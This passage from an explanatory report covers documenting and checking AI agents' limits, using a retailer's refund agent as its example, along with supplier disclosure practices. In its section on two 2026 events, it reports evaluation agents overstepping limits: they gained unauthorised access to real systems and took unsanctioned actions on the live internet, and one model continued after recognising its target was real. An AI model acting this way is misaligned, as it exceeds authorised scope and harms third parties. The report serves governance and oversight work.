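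Once those entries exist, the company can do the full assessment and correct the first result if necessary. It can stop adding detail when no plausible answer would change the decision. The retailer needs to know whether the refund tool itself enforces the $5,000 cap, but not whether the error rate is 2.0% or 2.3%, because the retailer would run the restricted version at either rate.

The same test applies to Khoo and colleagues' method for choosing which risks to address. The company rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then sets a minimum for each. Their example, a research agent, has 38 possible risks. With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, and the team has to apply 17 controls. This keeps the work manageable, but if a risk has to reach both minimums, the method drops a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of 2. The open version's $200,000 day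 could easily be such a risk. A company that uses thresholds should keep every risk with the highest impact rating, however unlikely it seems.

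## Checking the record against the running system

The retailer chose the restricted version of its agent because the refund tool enforces a cap of $5,000 in any 24 hours. If the cap existed only in the agent record, the retailer could lose $200,000 in a day, a risk it has not accepted. Someone therefore has to compare the record with the live system before launch and after any change that could make the record wrong.

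### Documented, instructed and enforced limits

A company can put a limit on an agent in a document, in the agent's instructions or in a control outside the model:

- A **documented** limit appears only in a policy or in the record. The model never receives it and no tool applies it, so it works only if a person acts on it.
- An **instructed** limit is part of the text that the model receives. The model will usually follow it, but unusual wording, a long conversation or an attacker's planted text can make it fail.
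- An **enforced** limit is a control such as a firewall or a rule in the refund tool. It blocks the action whatever the model produces.

IMDA prefers enforced limits to prompts, which tend to vary from one user to another, but makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a second model may be the best safeguard. If a limit is less reliable, it advises adding monitoring or human review. A company can only follow that advice if it knows which of its limits are the weak ones, so the record should give the kind of each limit:

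| The retailer's limit | Kind | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 of unapproved refunds in any 24 hours | Enforced | Refund tool |
| Employee approval above a customer's $100 total | Enforced | Refund tool, which needs an approval code |
| Email only the customer who wrote the ticket | Instructed | Agent's instructions; the mail server accepts any address |
| Read only the records that the ticket concerns | Documented | Nowhere in the system |

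Without the middle column, all four limits would look equally safe. Only the last two protect customer data, and neither would stop a successful prompt injection.

### How to check a record

The check starts with the tools and credentials. The reviewer exports the tool list from the live system, since the design documents and the test copy may differ from it, and compares it with the inventory. Any live tool missing from the inventory is a risk nobody has assessed. If a listed tool no longer exists, someone may have replaced it with another one.

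The next step is to check what each credential permits. The retailer decided earlier to remove the order look-up account's ability to edit orders. If someone updated the record that day but the database administrator never made the change, the record would make the agent look safer than it is. Only the database's own list of account rights would show the error.

The next step is to compare the logged calls with the inventory. Every call should match a listed tool, a permission and a limit, and a program can check all 8,000 of the day's calls. The program should also use the connected systems' logs, because the harness records only the calls that pass through it. If the payment system shows 163 refunds from the agent's account and the harness shows 160, either something else is using the account or the agent can reach the payment system without going through the harness. IMDA recommends monitoring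 several layers for similar reasons, and also recommends making sure that nobody can delete the logs of an agent's failures.

Logs record what an agent has done, which may be much less than it could do. If the retailer's logs show no refund above $500 in a year, the limit may be working, or there may be no limit and the agent may never have tried to issue a larger refund.

The tester therefore has to attempt forbidden actions in a test environment. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering did this for City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company whose internal agent answers questions from company data. Knovel used seven user accounts and four areas of data. From accounts with restricted access, its testers gradually steered conversations towards data the user was not allowed to see. They then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received.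 The case study does not include the results.

Conversations like these test the whole system, so they can't show which part of it blocked a request. If the retailer's agent declines to refund $600, the tester doesn't know whether the refund tool would have paid. A second test should bypass the model and send the request straight to the tool with the agent's credential. If the tool rejects the request, the tool itself enforces the limit.

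Testing an instructed limit takes many more attempts than testing an enforced one, because a model's output varies. If an agent resists 100 attempts to make it email a stranger, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, if customers made ten such attempts a day, about two a week would succeed. A few requests on either side of the limit are enough to test a fixed rule in the refund tool.

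The test environment also has to resemble the live one. The World Economic Forum warns that sandboxes can't fully reproduce production, and wants each test result tied to a specific configuration. The retailer could confirm the most important limits on the live system with a dummy order and, if a refund gets through, cancel it before the nightly payment run. It should also check that it can pause the agent and revoke its access.

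Finally, the reviewer takes a sample of actions and traces each one to a named person. For a refund, the reviewer should be able to find the agent's identity, the rule that allowed the refund, anyone who approved it and the person accountable for the agent. The retailer would fail this check on customer records because the agent shares an account with the weekly sales report, so the database log can't show which of the two read a particular record. A trace can also lead to someone who left the company months ago.

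The first two checks can be automated and run daily. The tests and traces take people's time, so it makes sense to repeat them less often, after relevant changes and perhaps every quarter.

### Policy Cards

A program can check a system against its rules only if the rules are machine-readable. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a format for such rules. A Policy Card is a structured file for one deployed agent. Each rule in it specifies who is acting, the action, the thing acted on, a condition, and an effect, which must be "allow", "deny" or "require escalation".

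The retailer's refund rules would look like this, with both totals including the refund under consideration:

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| Customer's 30-day total is at most $100, and unapproved refunds in the past 24 hours are at most $5,000 | Allow |
| Customer's 30-day total is at most $500, and at least one of the limits above is exceeded | Require escalation |
| Customer's 30-day total is above $500 | Deny |

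A card also covers obligations, meaning things that must happen in certain circumstances. The retailer would need one because "deny" blocks the refund but doesn't make the agent hand the case to a person. Other sections cover logging, performance targets, approval of changes and links to frameworks such as NIST's. Any exception needs an approver, a justification and an expiry date.

Mavračić wrote example Policy Cards for a bank's payments agent, a medical triage assistant and a military planning assistant, and checked them with a validator. The validator checks, among other things, that required sections are present, that dates are in a sensible order and that the logs contain the evidence a rule calls for. The examples show that one format can hold rules from very different fields. The paper reports no measurements from a live agent, so it doesn't show that agents with Policy Cards break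 fewer rules. Mavračić leaves translating the cards into the languages that existing enforcement systems use for future work.

A valid card can still contain rules that leave gaps or overlap. In the rules printed for the payments agent, a low-risk payment of 5,000 to a familiar payee triggers none of the three effects, while a payment of 500 with a location mismatch can trigger both "allow" and "require escalation". The paper prints only a selection of the rules, so the full card may deal with both cases. But the validator's listed checks don't cover gaps or overlaps, so the retailer would have to test for them itself.

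The record should also identify the program that applies the card and where that program gets its facts. Mavračić describes gateways that evaluate each action, but also agents that read their own card and decide whether they are complying. In the second arrangement, the rules are only instructed limits, even though the file is identical. A gateway would also enforce little if it accepted the agent's own figure for a customer's 30-day total, because that figure could be wrong.

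### Two events of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen when a stated boundary is false. The company was testing its Claude models' hacking skills in environments that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it open. The models had been through safety training, but they ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products.

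Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

An accurate record would have listed internet access as open, and someone would have had to close or justify it before the tests began. But a record copied from the prompt would have repeated the prompt's mistake, so comparing the two would not have revealed it. Only trying to connect from inside the environment could have shown whether access was open. Anthropic lists checking every access path beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

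Reviewing a sample of runs would have been a poor substitute because only six of the 141,006 runs were affected. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

A record could not have controlled what the models did once they were online. In one incident, the model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while in another a newer model stopped. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the access, but that limit would still have depended on the model following its instructions.

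The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, knew that its agents could reach the internet. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. The agents did not break out of the sandbox, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes.

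Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). The other two occurred in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% rate can't be applied elsewhere, because all the runs involved one difficult challenge and some agents reused material that earlier ones had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules.

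Even if the tool and permission entries in a record of this test had been entirely accurate, the actions would still have been possible. Two other entries might have helped. One is a decision boundary for internet use. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing AISI's technical report, points out that the agents had not been told what they were prohibited from doing online. The other is the purpose of the internet access. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, so a reviewer who saw that purpose next to "open internet" might have suggested a narrower permission.

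The second is a condition for reopening approval. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. If the record had required fresh approval for each new model, AISI would have had to reconsider the risk, though reviewers might have reached the same judgement because AISI did not anticipate how far the agents would go. The record also would not have detected the agents' actions. AISI's general security monitoring detected them up to three days after they began, and AISI is now introducing monitoring of each evaluation as it runs.

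Both accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests, and both involved hacking tasks with safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often a customer-service agent would misbehave. They are better evidence that capable organisations can be wrong about an agent's boundaries or leave an old approval in place too long.

### Which changes reopen approval

IMDA suggests defining in advance which technical, environmental, performance and regulatory changes trigger a review. For the retailer, the main triggers might be:

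| Change | Example | What it can make false | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier releases a new version | Error rates and every instructed limit | Full |
| Tool | The refund tool gains an option | The tool's inventory entry and limits | Full if the tool moves money or sends data out |
| Permission | The order look-up account can edit orders again | Permission and reversibility | Full |
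| Instructions | New wording for apologies | Instructed limits | Light, unless a limit depends on the changed text |
| Context | The retailer starts selling in another country | Scope, relevant laws and tested languages | Full |

The row on instructions is sometimes stricter than the light review IMDA suggests for small prompt changes. A light review is enough when the important limits are enforced outside the prompt. If only a sentence in the prompt stops the agent from emailing strangers, editing that sentence is as serious as changing a permission.

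An agent's context can change even when nobody changes the agent. In another IMDA case study, the company Cyber Sierra found that its agent for answering security questionnaires became inaccurate when its document store contained expired versions of documents. The retailer's agent could keep applying last year's returns policy. Incidents and a rising error rate should also reopen approval, since they suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

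The deployment owner and the accountable risk owner approve the World Economic Forum's profile before implementation. They also sign the release, along with security or compliance staff where the risk requires it. After release, the agent's manager proposes changes, and a person has to review each one before it takes effect. Changes to scope, context or risk need new signatures. The playbook also advises deciding in advance who settles disagreements between the operations owner and the risk owner. At the retailer, the head of customer service and the risk owner would both sign a full review. A light review might need only her signature, provided she didn't write the change.

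Approval can also expire automatically. In IMDA's account of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a new authorisation each month, specifying which employee records it may use and the most it may transfer. The company's hardware blocks anything outside those terms. Monthly authorisation suits a monthly task better than one that runs all day, but the retailer could still set an end date on its agent's authority.

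In the World Economic Forum's change log, each entry after the release baseline lists the sections that changed and the reason. Mavračić uses three-part version numbers and stores a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so that any later alteration can be detected. The retailer could raise the first number for changes that need a full review, the second for those that need a light one, and the third for text corrections. If each log entry also includes the record's version number, an investigator can find out which rules applied to a refund six months ago.

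The last entry should cover the agent's retirement. Someone has to cancel its credentials, stop any automatic jobs and reassign its work. Otherwise, an agent that no longer has an owner may still be able to issue refunds.

### A small change that makes the record false

Suppose the payments team releases version 3.2 of the refund tool, which can issue store credit as well as card refunds. The team considers this a convenience for customers, and nobody changes the agent's model, instructions or credentials. But the code that enforces the limits counts only card refunds, and the tool can now issue up to $100 in store credit per request.

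The record still lists version 3.1 and an enforced cap of $5,000 on all refunds, credits and vouchers, but the cap now covers only cards. A fault that issued $100 of credit on each of the day's 2,000 tickets would cost $200,000. The retailer chose the restricted version to avoid that loss.

Comparing the live tool definition with the saved copy would reveal the new option, but comparing logged calls with the inventory might miss it because the tool's name is unchanged. Requesting credit through the tool after the cap had been reached would show that the limit no longer held.

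### Whether records become paperwork

A common objection to agent records is that they stop matching the system. Engineers change tools every week, but the record changes only when someone has time to edit it. Reviewers may then approve a description of an agent that no longer exists, which is arguably worse than having no description, because they will stop checking. Mavračić similarly complains that companies scatter their rules across policy documents, configurations and code comments, all of which drift.

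The usual reply is to generate the record from the configuration. A program can list the live tools, versions, accounts, permissions and numerical limits every night. The World Economic Forum expects its profile to move towards a machine-readable format that software can compare between versions and enforce while the agent runs. A nightly listing would have corrected the outdated version number in the store-credit example, and people are unlikely to keep such details current by hand for long.

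A record generated from the running system can't show the agent's purpose, the reasons for its limits, the risks the company has accepted or who accepted them. It also omits any prohibition that nobody has built into the system. For example, it would leave out the retailer's rule against reading unrelated customers' records, even though that rule needs the most attention.

Another weakness of a fully generated record is that it always agrees with the system. If an engineer typed $50,000 instead of $5,000 for the daily cap, the record would also list $50,000, and comparing it with the system would not reveal the error. To detect it, the retailer needs a separate statement of what it intended.

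It is therefore best to generate the account of what the agent can do automatically from the running system, and have people write down what it is allowed to do and why. A program can compare the two each night and send any differences to the deployment owner. The human-written part can be short, perhaps two pages for the retailer's agent, and most of it will change only when the company changes its policy.

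## Documenting an agent bought from a supplier

Suppose the retailer had bought a finished customer-service agent instead of building one. The vendor runs the harness and chooses the model, and the retailer connects its own order, customer and payment systems. The contract lets the vendor add tools without notice. The retailer cannot export the live tool list or keep the model on a fixed version, so part of the record has to come from the vendor, which may not supply all of it.

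### Dividing the record

| Part of the record | The provider supplies | The deployer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended uses, and uses to avoid | The job the agent does in this company |
| Components | Model and version, harness, subcontractors | The systems the agent connects to |
| Tools | Every available tool and its effects, including those that are off by default | The tools in use, with the permissions and credentials granted |
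| Approvals | The available settings and their defaults | The chosen settings, and who approves what |
| Known limits | Test results, with the configuration tested | Results of its own trial |
| Updates | What can change, and with how much notice | Who reviews a change, and what the agent may do in the meantime |
| Responsibility | A contact for faults and incidents | The deployment owner and the risk owner |

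The provider's entries state facts about the product, while the deployer's mostly record decisions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed enterprise agent as made jointly by the provider and the deployer, neither of whom can fully see the other's part.

HubSpot's Breeze agents, one of the case studies, require approval for actions by default, but customers can change this setting, and agents that start automatically when data changes can run without approval. A customer who copied "requires approval" from the product documentation might be recording a default that no longer applies. Breeze also selects among OpenAI's models automatically, so a customer may not know which version handled a particular task.

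If the retailer's vendor did the same, nobody at the retailer would know that the model version had changed, so the retailer couldn't apply its rule of sending every refund back to an employee when there is a new version.

### The documents suppliers issue

Suppliers' documents have similar names, and their titles are a poor guide to their contents. A model card should describe a model, but HubSpot publishes a "Model Card" for its agents. A system card should describe a whole system, but Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 is mainly about a model. The term "agent card" has two different meanings.

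One is a file that helps agents find each other through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). A service publishes the file at a standard web address, where other agents can read it. As specification.website's *A2A agent cards* explains, it must give the agent's name, description, version, connection details, accepted inputs and outputs, "capabilities" and "skills". Both of those last terms can mislead a risk reviewer:

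- **Capabilities** are optional features of the protocol, such as streaming a response, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. They don't include actions such as issuing refunds.
- **Skills** are the kinds of work the agent offers to do. Another agent reads them when deciding where to send a task, so the Agentic AI Foundation considers their examples "closer to product copy than to documentation".

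The vendor's card might list a skill called "resolve order problems". Another agent could then send the vendor's agent a complaint about a broken lamp, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the card whether that agent can pay out $10 or $1,500. The software company Storyteq tells readers of its A2A documentation not to expect fields for tools, permissions or model selection. The omission is deliberate, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work.

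The other kind of agent card, from *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, is a summary for people who govern agents. The paper drew on interviews with 10 practitioners and experts at companies expanding their use of agents, and on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. The interviewees wanted a card to give the agent's owner, developer, risk assessment, inputs and outputs, direct abilities and expected behaviour, along with the tools, autonomy level and evidence of least privilege mentioned earlier.

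They also wanted a company-wide inventory of agents, which nearly all of them considered the first step, and a graph of what each agent connects to. The graph is particularly important for a bought agent. One interviewee worried that a third party's agent might have access to a fourth or fifth party that nobody had authorised. Another, in healthcare, said an employee with access to patient data could create an agent and share it with a colleague without that access, who could then get the data through the agent. The retailer would have the same problem if the head of customer service connected the vendor's agent through her own login.

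In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic blocks on policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. Only the "highly critical" share, 40%, is given for human oversight of high-impact decisions, so it doesn't show that executives care less about oversight. The paper doesn't explain how either group was recruited. Its two authors work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they recommend that governance platforms generate the cards. The list of fields is useful as a set of questions, but the percentages may not represent companies in general.

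The next table shows what each document typically contributes to an agent record.

| Entry in the agent record | Model card | System card for an agent | A2A card | Governance agent card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Yes | Usually | Blank (the version is the agent's) | Not among the requested fields |
| Tools | Blank | Those in the supplier's product | Blank | Yes |
| Permissions granted | Blank | Supplier's defaults at most | Blank | Yes, with evidence of least privilege |
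| Decision boundaries | Blank | Default approvals at most | Blank | Partly, as expected behaviour |
| Autonomy conditions | Blank | Default approvals at most | Blank | A level, without the conditions |
| Test results | For the model | For the agent as the supplier set it up | Blank | Summary in the risk assessment |
| Deployer's owner | Blank | Blank | Blank | Yes |

An agent's system card is the most informative document that suppliers already publish. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, for example, covers compliance with usage policies, false statements, cyber capabilities and resistance to users who try to make the agent break its rules. But tests in the supplier's own virtual browser can't show how the agent would behave with the retailer's refund tool.

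The governance card has the fewest blanks, but the supplier and the customer would have to complete it together.

### What suppliers disclose in public

Staufer and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on disclosure. From 95 candidates, they chose 30 prominent, general-purpose agents that people could use without software engineering skills: 12 chat agents, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise agents. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information available by 31 December 2025, and another annotator reviewed every entry. They didn't test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

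They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). (The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives 198, which the paper's current version has replaced.) The gaps were concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (about 8%). Suppliers usually disclose their prices, models and advertised uses, but they disclose much less about what happens when an agent goes wrong.

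| Information | Result for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Support for MCP | Documented for 20 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | Documented for 20, and missing for 4 that act autonomously |
| Isolation from other systems | Documented for 9 |
| Guardrails against harmful actions | None documented for 9 |
| Results of the supplier's own safety tests | None for 25 |
| Testing by a third party | No information for 23 |
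| Whether the agent says it is an AI by default | No information for 21 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | Published for 9 |

Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One passage of the paper counts two.) According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents have frontier levels of autonomy, and only 4 of those disclose any safety evaluations of the agent itself. Leon Staufer argues that many developers "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath".

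The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion about a broader group of agents. It found ample information on what agents could do and little on how developers managed the risks. The two editions used different selection criteria and fields, so comparing them doesn't show whether disclosure has improved.

Disclosure about a model is also a poor guide to disclosure about an agent. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic rating of what developers publish about their models, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent for IBM's watsonx agent product, one of the four with this gap. The average model score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new criteria and newly rated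 companies may explain part of the fall.

Enterprise agents had the largest share of empty safety fields (66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents). The index covers only public information, though, and a vendor may show paying customers test reports that it doesn't publish. A filled field can also contain very little, since the average entry is 14 words long. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but its entry on internal safety tests is only a reference to a section of the Opus 4.5 system card.

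A retailer that asks for safety evidence will often receive a security certificate instead. Staufer and colleagues found no safety framework for 10 of the agents, compared with 5 for which they found no compliance standard. Certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are useful evidence of how a supplier protects data, but not of whether the agent can, for example, email a stranger.

### Asking for the missing facts

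The retailer should first ask the vendor, and write the answers into the contract. It might ask for:

- a complete list of tools, including those that are off by default, and a way to download the current list at any time
- new tools to stay off until the retailer enables them
- 30 days' notice before the model changes
- the names of subcontractors whose models, tools or agents handle the retailer's data
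- logs of every tool call
- notice of incidents within three days, with the model and version involved.

The second request protects the retailer better than a promise of notice, because a tool that starts switched off stays off even if nobody reads the notice or acts on it in time.

The request about incidents matters because public reports often leave out what a customer needs. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents caused harm their operators hadn't intended. Companies took a median of 70 days from the agent's first action to disclose an incident, and only 12% of the reports gave the exact model and version. Without that detail, the retailer couldn't tell whether its own agent had the same fault. The ledger omits unreported incidents, and Manifold Security, which compiled it, sells AI security.

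A contract gives the retailer a claim against a vendor that breaks its promise, but it doesn't stop the new tool from working. A small retailer may also have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

### Finding out in a restricted trial

The retailer can check some of the vendor's answers by running the agent on invented customers and orders, with no access to real money. The retailer should try several kinds of ticket, because the agent may use some tools only rarely. If the agent uses a tool on one ticket in 1,000, a trial of 500 tickets has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tickets.

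The retailer's logs show only the calls that reach its own systems, so they won't include web fetch requests if the tool runs on the vendor's servers. The retailer can still test for them, for example by putting a unique web address in a test ticket and watching for a visit. It could also give each invented customer an email address that appears nowhere else. A message to one of those addresses from an unknown sender would show that the data had gone further than the vendor said.

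A trial can't reveal tools that the vendor adds later. The retailer could rerun a fixed set of test tickets every night and investigate any change in the results, but this would miss a new tool that none of those tickets calls for.

### Limiting what the retailer hands over

The vendor controls the harness, so the retailer can't block unreviewed tools there, which would be the simplest protection if it ran the agent itself. The retailer still controls the accounts it gives the agent. It can set its payment system to enforce the refund limits and the $5,000 daily cap, and its customer database to return only the record of the person who wrote the ticket.

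These limits work only on tools that need the retailer's systems:

| Tool the vendor might add | Would the retailer's limits stop it? |
|---|---|
| Store credit through the retailer's payment system | Yes, if the agent's account can't issue credit |
| Search of past conversations stored by the vendor | No, and one customer's details could reach another |
| Calls to customers on the vendor's phone line | No, and the agent could promise a refund by phone |
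| Filling in forms on other websites | No, and the agent could send out anything it has read |

Three of the four additions would get past the retailer's controls, because the vendor already has the data they use. The retailer can reduce the damage by sending less data. To handle a ticket about a broken lamp, the agent needs the order and perhaps a delivery address, but probably not five years of purchases. At 2,000 tickets a day, the vendor will still accumulate a lot of personal data.

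### Recording an unknown, or declining the purchase

Some facts will still be missing, and an empty cell doesn't show why. Staufer and colleagues distinguish "None found", meaning that they found no public information, from "None", meaning that they confirmed the feature doesn't exist. The retailer needs similar labels, such as "vendor says no", "tested, none found" and "asked, no answer". An entry for the vendor's future tools might contain:

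- **Unknown:** which tools the vendor will add, and when
- **Asked:** 5 October 2026, and the vendor refused to promise notice
- **Assumption:** the agent can send anything it reads to outsiders
- **Limits in place:** one customer's record per ticket, without purchase history
- **Accepted by:** the risk owner, until 31 January 2027

The assumption lets the risk assessment continue without the missing fact. The end date keeps the gap from becoming permanent. The risk owner has to decide whether the company can accept the assumption.

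The company should decline the purchase if something it doesn't know about the agent could cause a loss that it won't accept and can't limit with its own controls. The retailer's own payment system caps refunds, so unknown tools matter less there than for customer data, which the retailer can't protect once the agent has read it.

The retailer could therefore buy the full agent if the vendor agrees to keep new tools off until the retailer enables them. If the vendor refuses, the retailer could buy a narrower service that uses an order number to answer questions about delivery dates and has no access to customer records. If the vendor sells only the full agent on its standard terms, the retailer should look elsewhere. If the retailer built its own agent, it would control the harness but still depend on a model supplier for some facts.

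### Whether suppliers should disclose more

Suppliers have some legitimate reasons to withhold detail. A precise description of the filters that detect prompt injection would help attackers avoid them. Instructions, tool code and test methods may be trade secrets that cost a lot to develop. Products also change quickly, so a published description may soon be wrong, and the supplier could face complaints even if it was accurate when published.

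Security is a strong reason to withhold details of the filters, but a much weaker reason to withhold a list of tools. Attackers can often find out what an agent does by using it, while the buyer, which has to limit the damage, may have only the sales material. Staufer and colleagues considered whether publishing gaps in safety information would guide attackers towards weak products, and concluded that the benefits outweighed this risk. They reported only information that was already public, so their reasoning doesn't extend to a supplier's confidential test results.

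Trade secrecy protects how a tool works, but a deployer mostly needs to know what the tool can do. A competitor would learn very little from "Sends email to any address". Customers need current information most when tools change every week, so rapid change is a reason to avoid printed documents more than a reason to avoid disclosure. The harness already contains the tool descriptions, so letting customers download them should take little work.

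Suppliers can avoid much of the conflict by disclosing different amounts to different readers. A public page could cover the agent's purpose, kinds of tools, default approvals and stop controls. Customers could get the full tool list and test reports under a confidentiality agreement, and an independent assessor could examine the details that would help attackers. A2A has a technical precedent for this. According to Google Cloud, an agent can provide an extended agent card to callers who have proved their identity.

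Suppliers seem unlikely to do this voluntarily. Staufer and colleagues think their results suggest that voluntary reporting isn't enough and that structured requirements may be needed. Existing law does little to help the retailer, because the EU AI Act's duty to give deployers instructions applies to high-risk systems, and a customer-service agent probably isn't one. Mandatory disclosure would cost small suppliers proportionally more, and some would probably respond with vague text. A short required list of facts that customers can test, such as the current tools, the default approvals and how to stop the agent, would limit both problems.
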